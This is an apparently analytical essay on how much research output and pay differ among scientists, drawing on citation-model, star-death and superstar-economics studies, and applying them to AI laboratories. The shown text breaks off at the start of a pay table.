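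Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half of his runs, one scientist wrote three of the 25 most cited papers, which would have about a 0.2% chance of happening if citations did not depend on the author. He also found a mistake in how Sinatra and colleagues calculated the results expected from pure luck. In his simulated data, the corrected pure-luck curve came much closer to the Q model's, although the Q model still fitted better.

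There is some direct evidence that scientists copy citations from other papers' reference lists. Simkin estimated from repeated misprints that they copy about 80% of their citations this way. In another case, 400 papers cited an article that didn't exist. It was a sample reference in a publisher's template, and some authors had forgotten to delete it.

But the simulation can't test the findings about timing, because every scientist publishes all 25 papers at the start. If reputation were the main cause of high citation counts, papers published after a breakthrough should do noticeably better than those published before, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference.

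Simkin's own check on mathematicians suggests that citations are a poor measure of merit, but not a meaningless one. Only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize (27%), one of the highest honours in mathematics, were among the world's 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on the list. Still, the winners were 29 times as likely to be on it as mathematicians overall, of whom 0.93% were.

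Simkin suggested in an earlier paper, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), that any ability behind a high Q is closer to a talent for marketing than for making a better product. Such a talent would be a lasting personal difference, but it would be of little use to a laboratory that wants better experiments.

### Success that breeds success

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists get more credit and resources than equally good but unknown colleagues. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. If each success makes the next one easier, two equally able researchers can end up differing widely in output because one had better luck at the start.

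The effect of past success on later success is hard to see in ordinary career records because ability also leads to repeated success. Petersen and colleagues found signs of the effect in the time between an author's successive papers in leading journals, but able researchers would keep publishing in those journals even without help from their reputation.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to distinguish a lasting advantage from a temporary boost after a success. They studied programmers who publish software packages and measured each project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. If a programmer has a lasting advantage, projects far apart in their career should be as similar in impact as neighbouring ones. If one success helps only the next few projects, the similarity should fade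 as projects get further apart.

Ibrahim and Zaki therefore fitted the correlation between projects k places apart with the formula A + Bρᵏ. A represents lasting differences between researchers, and Bρᵏ represents momentum, which fades as k grows because ρ is less than one. Across about 14,000 careers, A was 0.25, so lasting differences explained about a quarter of the variance in impact. A made up only 19% of A + B, and momentum made up the rest.

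The split between the two is much less certain than that figure suggests. Ibrahim and Zaki had no data on package dependencies between early 2020 and August 2022, so they used estimates for that period. Leaving out the affected measurements raised the lasting share from 19% to 100% in one half of the sample, and from 18% to 35% in the other.

They also compared the same people before and after the arrival of ChatGPT and found no change in the lasting part beyond what ageing had produced in an earlier group. They could have missed a change in A of less than about 0.23, and their data end in September 2025, before the much more capable coding agents of 2026.

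Prizes and grants provide a better test when they go to one of two people who were about equally good beforehand. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder. They compared citations to papers the winners had published before the appointment with citations to similar papers by other scientists. The appointment couldn't have improved those earlier papers, so any extra citations must have come from the winner's new status.

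Citations rose after the appointment, but the increase was small and short-lived. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the winner had been less well known. The small effect agrees with the finding that a scientist's papers do no better after a breakthrough than before it. Reputation attracts citations, but apparently too few to explain a fourfold difference in Q among established scientists.

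Money seems to accumulate much more readily. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with applicants who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost the same, so who won was close to chance. The winners later received more than twice as much funding, as Ibrahim and Zaki also report. This was partly because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards.

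This result concerns funding rather than discoveries, and the extra money may not have doubled anyone's output. But it shows that a large difference in resources can start with a tiny difference in merit.

Some researchers have instead looked for the Matthew effect in the shape of the distribution. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, counted federal grants to 524 American biologists and 1,323 computer scientists. The median biologist had 16 grants and the most successful had 213, or 13 times as many. The median computer scientist had 8 and the most successful had 79. A log-normal fitted the upper tails better than a power law, which Zhukov and colleagues take as a sign of fairly open competition in which skill has repeated chances to affect the outcome. They would expect a power law if early winners kept winning at everyone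 else's expense.

The shape of the distribution can't settle the question, though, because Joo and colleagues also expect a log-normal when past output raises future output in proportion, which is a form of the Matthew effect. The effect of funding is more informative. The tails became thinner when funding was temporarily more plentiful, so the gap between top and median researchers depends partly on how scarce money is, not only on how much people differ.

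### Laboratories and assistants

A star professor's papers are usually the work of a whole laboratory. In the earlier example, Ada wrote 12 papers in five years and Ben wrote 3. Suppose Ada's group has 12 people and Ben's has 3, and each group publishes one paper per person, always with its leader as an author. Ada's output is 4 times Ben's, but the groups are equally productive per person. Dividing credit among co-authors doesn't remove the gap. If every paper has two authors, Ada gets credit for 6 papers and Ben for 1.5, still a ratio of 4.

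*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a researcher's workplace matters. The study followed 2,453 early-career researchers at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. It compared people who had trained at similar places but worked at departments of different prestige, and people who had trained at different places but worked at similar departments.

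The prestige of a researcher's current department predicted how many papers they went on to write, but the prestige of the place where they had trained did not. Both places affected citations. Way and colleagues found that the workplace explained later output better than the idea that top departments hire and keep people who were already more productive. But universities don't assign jobs at random, and a hiring committee may notice promise that doesn't yet show in a candidate's record.

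Larger research groups seem to be the main reason for the workplace effect. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022), Zhang, Wapman and colleagues combined employment and publication records for 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. Prestigious universities had more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors led larger groups and published more.

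This advantage appeared mainly in fields where groups usually publish together. Professors at prestigious universities published hardly any more papers without their group members than other professors, and their group members were not much more productive than those elsewhere. If the professors were far more talented, some of the advantage should have appeared in their work without their groups.

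The size of a group partly reflects the ability of its leader, because funders give money to people they consider good, and attracting and directing a dozen assistants takes skill. The studies of inventors described earlier found that people matter considerably more than companies, but in those studies any advantage that follows a person between jobs counts as the person's own, and that could include having assistants.

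Group size matters a great deal for the 14-fold gap in total citations, because the number of papers accounts for more of that gap than Q does. Nobody has measured exactly how much of the variance is due to the person. If it were half, the ratio at the 99.9th percentile would fall from 14 to 6.4, and if it were a quarter, to 3.7. (These figures treat the personal part as log-normal and independent of the rest.)

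### Predicting future output

Past citations help to identify people who will do well later. Sinatra and colleagues ranked physicists by several measures and checked which ranking put Nobel laureates nearest the top. Q did best, ahead of total citations, and the number of papers did worst. Q still did best when it was estimated from early papers alone. But Daniel and Todd point out that an estimate based on someone's first six years can't be made until 16 years into their career, because the last papers need ten years to collect their citations.

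Sinatra and colleagues also used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index, the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations. At the 40th paper, 71% of scientists had an h-index within two standard deviations of the prediction. About 95% should have if the model's uncertainty estimates were right, so careers are less predictable than a fixed Q and random luck imply. Some of this accuracy was also easy to achieve, because the h-index includes later citations to the first 20 papers.

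Longer records are more reliable in software too. When Ibrahim and Zaki split each programmer's projects into two random halves, the correlation between the halves' average impact was 0.29 for programmers with at least three projects and 0.53 for those with at least ten.

Test scores from adolescence avoid some of these problems, because few teenagers have a scientific reputation or a laboratory. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, scored out of 42. Daniel and Todd report that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Someone with a perfect score would have 2.3 times the publications and about 4 times the citations of someone who scored 10.

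Agarwal and Gaulé found the relationship almost as strong among participants who later earned doctorates in mathematics, and when they compared people from the same university. So differences in where people trained don't explain it. A high score could still bring opportunities, and some countries prepare their teams much better than others. Mathematicians also depend less on equipment and assistants than most scientists, so ability may explain more of the gap in mathematics than in a field where experiments are expensive.

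Other early tests distinguish among people who are already exceptional. Daniel and Todd cite a study of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for verbal or mathematical ability before age 13. By age 40 they had achieved, on average, at least as much as people from the top 1 in 100 had by age 50.

Even good predictions of researchers' future output differ less from one researcher to another than their past output did, because the luck behind an extreme record doesn't carry over to the next paper (regression to the mean).

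In the Q model, Q accounts for 0.21 of the total variance of 1.14 in a single paper's log citations, or 18%. A physicist whose only paper is at the 99.9th percentile has 27 times the median citations. On a logarithmic scale, 18% of that lead should carry over to their next paper, giving it 27 to the power 0.18, or about 1.8, times as many citations as the next paper of someone with a median record. Averaging over n papers divides the variance due to luck by n.

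| Papers in the record | Typical citations per paper at the 99.9th percentile ÷ median | Predicted citations of the next paper ÷ prediction for a median record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | 4.1 |

As the record gets longer, the observed gap shrinks and the predicted gap grows until they meet at 4.1, the ratio for Q itself. With five papers, the best records are 7 times the median, but an employer should expect less than half of that lead to continue.

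These predictions also assume that everything that contributes to Q stays the same. An employer who hires a physicist away from a famous department and a large group should expect a smaller lead than the one in the table, reduced by the amount the department and group contributed.

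## What happens when elite researchers die, leave or are expelled

Even a perfect estimate of a scientist's Q would describe only the papers that carry the scientist's name. Those papers overstate the scientist's contribution if a rival would have made the same discoveries a few months later, and understate it if the scientist's advice saves colleagues years of work. To tell which error is larger, we need evidence on what other people produce without the scientist.

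Sudden deaths provide evidence of how a scientist affects colleagues' output because, unlike retirements and job changes, their timing doesn't depend on how the scientist's research is going. Colleagues also can't prepare for them. If the colleagues' output then changes relative to that of similar researchers who didn't lose a colleague, the death is the likely cause.

### Building the comparison

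Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured what the deaths of eminent life scientists did to their co-authors. They worked in five steps:

1. They listed 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the field, who stood out for grants, citations, patents or major honours.
2. They found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Obituaries usually gave the cause of death, and 112 had died suddenly and unexpectedly.
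3. They identified 5,267 co-authors of these 112 stars on the faculties of American medical schools, or 47 per star.
4. For 96% of the co-authors, they found a match among the co-authors of living stars. The match had a career of similar length, a similar publication record up to that year and a similar history of work with a star of similar standing.
5. They compared how the output of the two groups changed after the death.

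Comparing the co-authors with their matches can reveal a loss that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. Suppose the dead stars' co-authors go from 10 papers a year to 11, while their matches go from 10 to 12. The co-authors publish more than before, but about 8% less than they would have if the stars had lived (11 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.92).

Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often articles in its journal are typically cited. They modeled the logarithm of expected output and estimated the effect of a death at −0.086, which means output was 8.2% lower than it would have been (e^−0.086 = 0.918). When they gave made-up dates of death to the matched group, the estimated effect was zero, as it should be.

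### What co-authors lose

Part of the 8.2% is lost joint work with the star, but the number of papers co-authors wrote without the star also fell, by 5.3%. Both losses took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because co-authors were still using the star's last ideas and spending grants they had already won. The losses then persisted, which makes grief an unlikely explanation.

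The estimated fall got smaller over successive drafts of the study. It was 8 to 18% for 137 stars in an early draft (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2007), 5 to 10% for 161 stars in another (Azoulay and colleagues, 2008), and 5 to 8% for the 112 sudden deaths in the final version.

A star might give collaborators skills that a joint project needs, access to money and influence, or ideas. The people who had worked with the star most often or most recently lost slightly more than others, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that missing skills were the main cause. There is also little evidence for lost access, since losses were not clearly larger when the star had sat on government grant panels, had co-authors who did, or had raised unusually large sums.

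The loss of ideas fits the results better. By the study's estimates, output fell by about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose own topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6% for the rest. (The study's text gives 12.2% for the first group, but this seems to be only the extra fall relative to the rest, calculated with the wrong sign.) Output fell by 11% for co-authors of the most cited quarter of stars, compared with 3% for co-authors of other stars, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

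### Losing an ordinary collaborator

Losing an ordinary collaborator might reduce researchers' output as much as losing a star, so a fall in collaborators' output after a star's death doesn't prove that stars are special. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They had applied for an average of 2.5 patents each, only slightly more than the 2.3 average for all inventors.

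Jaravel and colleagues matched each dead inventor with a living one who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They used patent and tax records to follow 14,150 co-inventors of the dead and 13,350 co-inventors of the living. They had not matched the co-inventors, but the two groups' patents and earnings followed similar paths until the deaths, which makes it more credible that the deaths caused the later gap.

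Eight years after an inventor's death, the co-inventors earned $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. An ordinary inventor's death can therefore reduce a partner's output by at least as much as a star scientist's death does, so the fall in output among a star's co-authors doesn't by itself show how much better the star was than other researchers.

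The two kinds of loss seem to differ. The inventors' patents fell by an average of about 9% over the years after a death, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the dead partner, so most of the loss was joint work. Among the star scientists' co-authors, about two-thirds of the percentage fall remained after removing joint papers, which again suggests that stars also supply ideas for other people's projects.

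Jaravel and colleagues also compared deaths by the dead inventor's earnings, as a rough guide to ability or seniority:

| Change in the survivor's yearly earnings | Dead partner in the lowest-paid quarter | Dead partner in the highest-paid quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor in the lowest-paid quarter | −$2,700 | −$6,600 |
| Survivor in the highest-paid quarter | +$900 | −$7,000 |

For low-paid survivors, losing a highly paid partner cost about 2.5 times as much as losing another low-paid one. This ratio is very uncertain because the margins of error are wide (one estimate is −$6,600, give or take about $6,800). For highly paid survivors, only the loss of a senior partner had a clear cost. Deaths of inventors in the top 2% by citations also had a much larger effect than other deaths.

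The losses were greatest in pairs that had worked together longest and had made the largest share of their patents together. Jaravel and colleagues found more support for the idea that partners learn to work together over several projects than for the idea that these pairs were a good match from the start. If so, hiring someone equally able doesn't immediately restore what the survivor has lost.

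### Productive stars and helpful stars

Two researchers with the same number of papers may differ greatly in how much they help others. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) measured immunologists' helpfulness by how often their peers thanked them in the acknowledgements of papers in the field's main journal. He classed scientists as highly helpful if they were in the top 20% for thanks in any year, and as highly productive if they were ever in the top 5% for both citations and papers weighted by journal.

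Oettl then studied the co-authors of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, using matched controls. The last column shows how the co-authors' journal-weighted output changed, leaving out papers they wrote with the scientist who died.

| Scientist who died | Deaths | Average papers by the time of death | Change in co-authors' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | 83 | −20% |
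| Productive only | 17 | 59 | +12% |
| Helpful only | 28 | 28 | −10% |
| Neither | 69 | 23 | −3% (could be zero) |

Scientists who were productive but not especially helpful had written twice as many papers as those who were helpful but not especially productive. Yet only the helpful group's co-authors lost output. An output ratio would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order if it were used to measure their effect on colleagues.

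The 12% gain is uncertain, though Oettl suggests that losing an unhelpful star may free up co-authors' time. When he analysed all four groups together and compared each with the deaths of ordinary scientists, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The losses for the two helpful groups remained, at 16% for productive helpers and 14% for the others. The estimate for unhelpful stars rests on only 17 deaths, and their many co-authors don't provide many independent tests, because one unusual death can affect dozens of them at once.

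The effect also depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. The deaths of people whom colleagues had thanked for advice and criticism reduced co-authors' output by about 15% more than other deaths did. Deaths of people thanked for technical assistance had no clear extra effect, presumably because someone else could take over the work. Co-authors published no fewer papers after losing a helpful star than after losing an ordinary scientist, but the papers were of lower quality, appearing in less cited journals and receiving fewer citations themselves.

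Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since authors may thank a powerful colleague out of politeness. Oettl's finding that advice mattered more than technical work fits real help better than politeness, but polite thanks to powerful scientists could also be most common for "advice". He also couldn't always separate sudden deaths from expected ones, although he saw no drop in the scientists' output before they died.

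### Colleagues who never worked with the star

Dismissals can be as informative as deaths when the reason for them has nothing to do with research. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists from German universities. According to Jaravel and colleagues, he found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. But Oettl notes that Waldinger found no effect on people who had only worked in the same department as a dismissed scientist, even if they shared the scientist's specialty.

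Inventors show the same contrast. Jaravel and colleagues found that, at companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, the patents and citations of the dead inventors' other coworkers rose slightly, perhaps because the death opened up a promotion or left them more of the budget. Inventors who shared a co-inventor with the deceased but had never worked with the deceased showed no clear effect.

These findings are compatible because "colleague" means different things in different studies. A department includes people who hardly ever discuss research with each other, so its average productivity can stay flat while that of a few close collaborators falls sharply. Azoulay and colleagues found that co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, but they warn that this result combines several effects. A local co-author may lose the star's ideas and protection but benefit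 from the institution's efforts to make up for the loss.

People seem to benefit from a star mainly when they have a working relationship with the star and work on the same subject. Co-authors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists lost nothing overall. Jaravel and colleagues also found no clear loss among inventors whose only connection to the deceased was having cited them.

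If a star raised the output of 100 colleagues by 1% each, the total gain would equal one extra colleague's work, but a study of a few hundred people could hardly distinguish a 1% effect from zero. The lack of a measurable effect on departments is therefore better evidence against a large benefit to each colleague than against a worthwhile total benefit.

### Leaving alone or together

When a researcher takes a job elsewhere, the old employer loses their work, but they can still contribute to research. The move may also make the researcher less productive. Oettl reports that a 2008 study by Groysberg and colleagues found that star security analysts did worse after changing firms, because much of their performance had depended on the firm they left. Security analysts assess companies for investors, so the comparison with scientists is only suggestive.

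Collaborators who move as a group may avoid that loss. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended on a team later produced fewer patents, and those patents had less impact. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive.

The inventors who moved together may have had the best prospects, so the move may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result fits the evidence that partners become more valuable to each other over time. It suggests that a company loses more when five close collaborators leave together than when five equally able but unconnected people leave, and that a competitor gains more by hiring the group.

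### Newcomers to a dead star's field

Most people who work on a star's topics have never written a paper with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what these non-collaborators do after the star dies. The title refers to physicist Max Planck's claim that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, about 41% of them suddenly. Azoulay and colleagues took every paper that each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they found articles on similar topics using an algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They treated each resulting set of articles as a subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's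 laboratory had 72 related articles. The researchers compared the 3,076 subfields of the stars who died with 31,142 built around similar papers by living stars.

After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. These counts exclude the stars' own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, so their decline removed about 2.3% of the subfield's papers, while the rise among everyone else added about 7.7%. This implies net growth of about 5%, close to the direct estimate of 5.2% for all authors. That estimate's margin of error runs from about −1% to 11%, so the subfields may not have grown at all.

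The 20.7% fall among collaborators is much larger than the 8.2% fall in the study of co-authors, probably partly because the 20.7% covers only narrow subfields, while the 8.2% covers everything the co-authors published. Some collaborators seem to have moved to other topics after the star died.

Nearly all of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere. The number of their papers in the most cited 1% of biomedical articles rose by 38%, while the number in the less cited half hardly changed.

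Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports Azoulay's view that the new work is probably "normal" science, the gradual change in consensus that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished from scientific revolutions. The psychologist Dean Simonton told Undark that it is still significant if even this ordinary progress depends on individual stars.

### Replacement or release?

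The newcomers may have arrived because stars are partly replaceable, and other people can answer the questions the star would have answered. Or the star may have been keeping people out. Either way, a star's own papers overstate what the star was adding to the subfield at the end of their life. But if stars keep people out, a laboratory might gain from giving newcomers more room while the star is still there.

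Azoulay and colleagues favour the explanation that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a dominant figure. Non-collaborators published 13% more papers after the death of a star who was cited more than the average star, but only 4% more, which could be chance, after the death of a less cited one. The growth was also greatest where the star's own work had been losing momentum.

Stars apparently didn't need to block newcomers deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on government grant review panels, and only three edited journals. Their collaborators may have had more influence. Fewer newcomers entered a subfield when many of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, and when the subfield's researchers formed a tight group, although some of these differences could be chance.

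These findings don't show that research would be better off without stars. In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, study co-author Joshua Graff Zivin said that stars are by definition very good for science. The study measures what changes when a star dies late in a successful career, so it can't measure what the star added when the subfield was new, and the subfield might not have existed without them.

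The newcomers' total number of papers and grants didn't rise, so their work in the dead star's subfield replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Across biomedical research as a whole, nobody made up for the papers lost when the star died. The new papers may have been more valuable than the ones they replaced, but nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have produced.

### Adding up the losses

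The average star in the study of co-authors had 47 co-authors. If each lost 5.3% of their output, the combined loss equals the output of about 2.5 co-authors. The star's own papers are also lost, and stars had published 140 articles by the time they died, 1.6 times as many as their co-authors' 88. By this count, a star's death removes about as many papers as four co-authors would produce.

That figure is very rough. It counts a lost paper twice if two of the star's co-authors would have written it together, but it leaves out students and anyone outside the medical schools. It also depends heavily on which study's percentage is used. Oettl's productive and helpful immunologists had 78 co-authors each, and a 20% loss for all of them would equal the output of about 16 co-authors.

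Neither 4 nor 16 is the number of median researchers one star is worth. More than a quarter of the co-authors in the first study belonged to the elite group themselves, which put them well above the median of their field. The death of an ordinary researcher would also have caused other people some loss. A fair comparison would divide the whole loss from a star's death by the whole loss from a median researcher's death, but these studies don't measure both in the same group.

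The fall in co-authors' output after a star dies can also understate how much the star helped them. Co-authors keep the methods and ideas they have already learned from the star, so the fall reflects only the loss of help they would have received later.

When a top researcher leaves a small laboratory, the loss of her own work may matter far more than the drop in her colleagues' output. Suppose Ada produces four times as much as each of her eight colleagues. If she leaves and their output falls by 5%, the laboratory loses four colleagues' worth of work from her and 0.4 from them. Hiring a replacement who produces as much as one colleague reduces the total loss from 4.4 to 3.4. A study of the eight colleagues alone would find the 5% drop but miss more than 90% of the loss from her departure.

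### Applying this to AI laboratories

None of these studies covers AI laboratories, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to industrial research. They also expect that in fields that need scarce and expensive equipment, the people who already control it, rather than newcomers, are likely to take over from a star. Outsiders can't easily enter a field of AI research that requires a large cluster of computers, so newcomers may do less to replace a lost star in AI than they did in biology, unless the laboratory hires them and lets them use its computers.

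Scarce equipment could also reduce how much a laboratory loses when a researcher leaves, because a colleague can run other experiments on the compute that researcher was using. The laboratory loses the difference between what the two would have learned from the same compute, plus whatever the departed researcher contributed to other people's projects. That difference could still be large if the departed researcher's main advantage was in choosing experiments.

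The damage may appear sooner than it did in biology. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors' losses built up gradually mostly in technologies where patents take a long time to produce. In faster-moving technologies, the losses appeared sooner and were just as lasting. But a laboratory's next model could look unaffected by a departure if most of the research behind it was already done.

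## Why pay can differ more than ability

The most a laboratory should pay to keep a top researcher depends on how much money it would lose if the next-best candidate took over. A large laboratory could lose a great deal even if the two were almost equally able, so researchers' pay can differ much more than their ability.

### Rosen's two conditions

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the superstar effect in a 1981 article. It arises when one person's work can serve a large market and a larger amount of worse work is a poor substitute for better work.

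Suppose every listener values one singer's recording at $10.00 and another's, which is 1% better, at $10.10. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so either singer could supply everyone. Even if the weaker singer gives recordings away, the better one can charge just under 10 cents and keep the whole audience, because a second copy of the weaker recording wouldn't make up for its lower quality. With 100 million listeners, the better singer earns nearly $10 million and the other earns nothing.

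A plumber who is 1% better than a rival gains little, because each repair takes time. If a repair is worth $200 and a plumber can do 500 a year, being 1% better adds $2 per repair, or $1,000 a year.

Real audiences have different tastes, so less popular singers keep some listeners. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 to 70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers earned $5 to 25 million. It also reports, using US labour statistics, that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. This fits Rosen's argument, although actors may also differ more than drivers in ability or in how much work they find.

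Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that artists can become stars without being more talented than others, whereas Rosen assumed that stars are at least somewhat better. People enjoy an artist more when their friends know the same work, so a singer who happens to start with a few more fans can become a star. Laboratories have stronger reasons than music fans to find out who is good, but they too may overvalue famous researchers.

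Perri (2012) raises a different objection in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, arguing that very unequal earnings can arise without Rosen's conditions and that small differences in quality may not be enough to produce them. A large pay gap can therefore come from either a small or a large difference in ability.

### The market for chief executives

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimated the size of the effect for chief executives, whose pay and companies' values are public. It used an assignment model, in which each company needs exactly one person for the job. Autor (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that employers in such a model can't combine many workers into one "super-worker", so wages need not be proportional to skill.

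In Gabaix and Landier's model, an executive with talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a company of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. The same talent is worth ten times as much at a company ten times as large. Large companies can outbid small ones, so the best executive runs the largest company, the second best the second largest, and so on.

Each company stops bidding when the extra pay for a slightly better executive would equal the extra value they would add. The difference in pay between two executives next to each other in the ranking is therefore the difference in their talent multiplied by C and by the size of the company. Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay.

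The sum depends on how company size and talent change with rank. Among large companies, size is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the company's rank. Nobody can observe talent directly, but Gabaix and Landier use a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in a population. For nearly all standard distributions, the gap in talent between neighbours near the top is roughly proportional to n raised to a fixed power, β − 1. With the parameter values they adopt, the pay equation becomes

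w(n) = D × S(n\*)^β × S(n)^(1 − β)

where w(n) is the pay of the executive ranked n, S(n) is the size of that executive's company, S(n\*) is the size of a reference company (they use the 250th largest) and D is a constant.

In real data, pay rises with roughly the cube root of company size, which implies that β is 2/3. A company ten times as large as another pays its chief executive about 2.2 times as much. If every company becomes six times as large, every chief executive's pay rises sixfold, even though none of them has become more able. Both pay and the value of large American companies rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003.

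The reference company was worth $25 billion and its chief executive earned about $8.3 million. By the model's estimate, replacing that executive for a year with the best one in the economy would raise the company's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the best executive earns 6.3 times as much (the cube root of 250), or about $53 million. The company would have to pay an extra $44 million to gain $4 million, so it doesn't try to hire that executive. At a company worth $1 trillion, the same 0.016% gain would be worth about $160 million.

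Pay in this model has a power-law tail, even though β = 2/3 implies that talent has a maximum. A heavy-tailed pay distribution therefore does not prove that ability is heavy-tailed.

The 0.016% is the difference between the best and the 250th executive's effect on a company's value, so it doesn't show how many times better the best one is. That ratio depends on how much the 250th adds compared with an unremarkable manager: the best executive adds twice as much if the 250th adds 0.016%, but 17 times as much if the 250th adds only 0.001%. The estimate also measures talent as companies perceive it. Gabaix and Landier expect true talent to vary more, since companies have only noisy evidence such as past performance.

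The model did fairly well on later data. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that between 2007 and 2009, average company value fell by 17% and executive pay by 28%. Over the next two years, company value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

The model fits other times and places less well. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese chief executives earned about a third as much as Americans at companies of the same size. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007) suggests that social convention held American pay down before 1970. Pay ratios can also depend on what people consider acceptable.

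### What a 1% improvement is worth to a laboratory

For an AI researcher, the nearest equivalent of company size is the amount of research they can influence. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research compute, a researcher who raises the yield of that compute by 1% adds as much as another $100 million of compute would. That researcher is therefore worth up to $100 million a year to the laboratory, however good their colleagues are.

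Headhunters seem to reason similarly. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, 宁 (2026) reports their argument that training a leading model can cost over $100 million, and that one top person's improvement to the training method may save about a tenth of that.

The pay ratio depends on what the median researcher adds and earns. Suppose a laboratory has $10 billion of compute, and the median researcher raises its yield by 0.5%, which is worth $50 million. If plenty of equally good people would take the job for $1 million, the median researcher earns only that. A top researcher who is twice as good adds $50 million more, so the laboratory would pay that person up to $51 million, or 51 times the median researcher's pay. This assumes that two median researchers sharing the same compute would largely repeat each other's work. At a laboratory with $1 billion of compute, the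 same top researcher could earn at most $6 million.

The researcher's share of the $51 million depends on the next-highest bidder. A rival with $5 billion of compute would offer up to $26 million, so pay should settle between $26 million and $51 million. If the rival expands to $9 billion of compute, the lower limit rises to $46 million, although neither researcher has improved.

A 1% improvement could be a large advantage for one person to provide. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, an equal share of the results would be 0.1%. If the median researcher adds that much, someone who adds 1% is ten times as good and can earn up to $91 million. Raising the ability ratio from 2 to 10 therefore raises the maximum pay ratio only from 51 to 91.

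Top researchers also have to be scarce to command very high pay. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for a limited number of ideas. If each top researcher finds half of the remaining ideas, the first finds 50 out of 100, but the tenth finds only about 0.1. A laboratory that already had nine top researchers would pay very little for a tenth.

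Epoch AI concludes that a 100-fold pay gap need not reflect a 100-fold gap in quality. It expects large pay gaps even if superstars are only slightly better than an average postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after a doctorate). The first claim follows from the arithmetic above, but the second depends on how much "slightly better" is worth. With $10 billion of compute, a 0.01% advantage would justify only $1 million of extra pay.

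Epoch AI also predicts that pay gaps will grow as research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, because people with deep intuition and management experience will gain the most. It suggests that $100 million a year might not be enough for a superstar. Agents let one person direct more research, but the prediction assumes that they can't supply good judgement themselves. If they could, laboratories would have less reason to pay people so much for it.

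### What AI researchers earn

The best data on pay come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). It links published papers to US employment records and follows 42,000 researchers who published mainly in AI and related fields from 2001 to 2021.

The table compares pay at the 99th percentile in the first and last years with men's typical pay in each decade, all in 2015 dollars. "Typical" is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is usually close to the median. (Women earned less in both sectors, so ratios to their typical pay would be higher.)

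| | 99th percentile | Typical man | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
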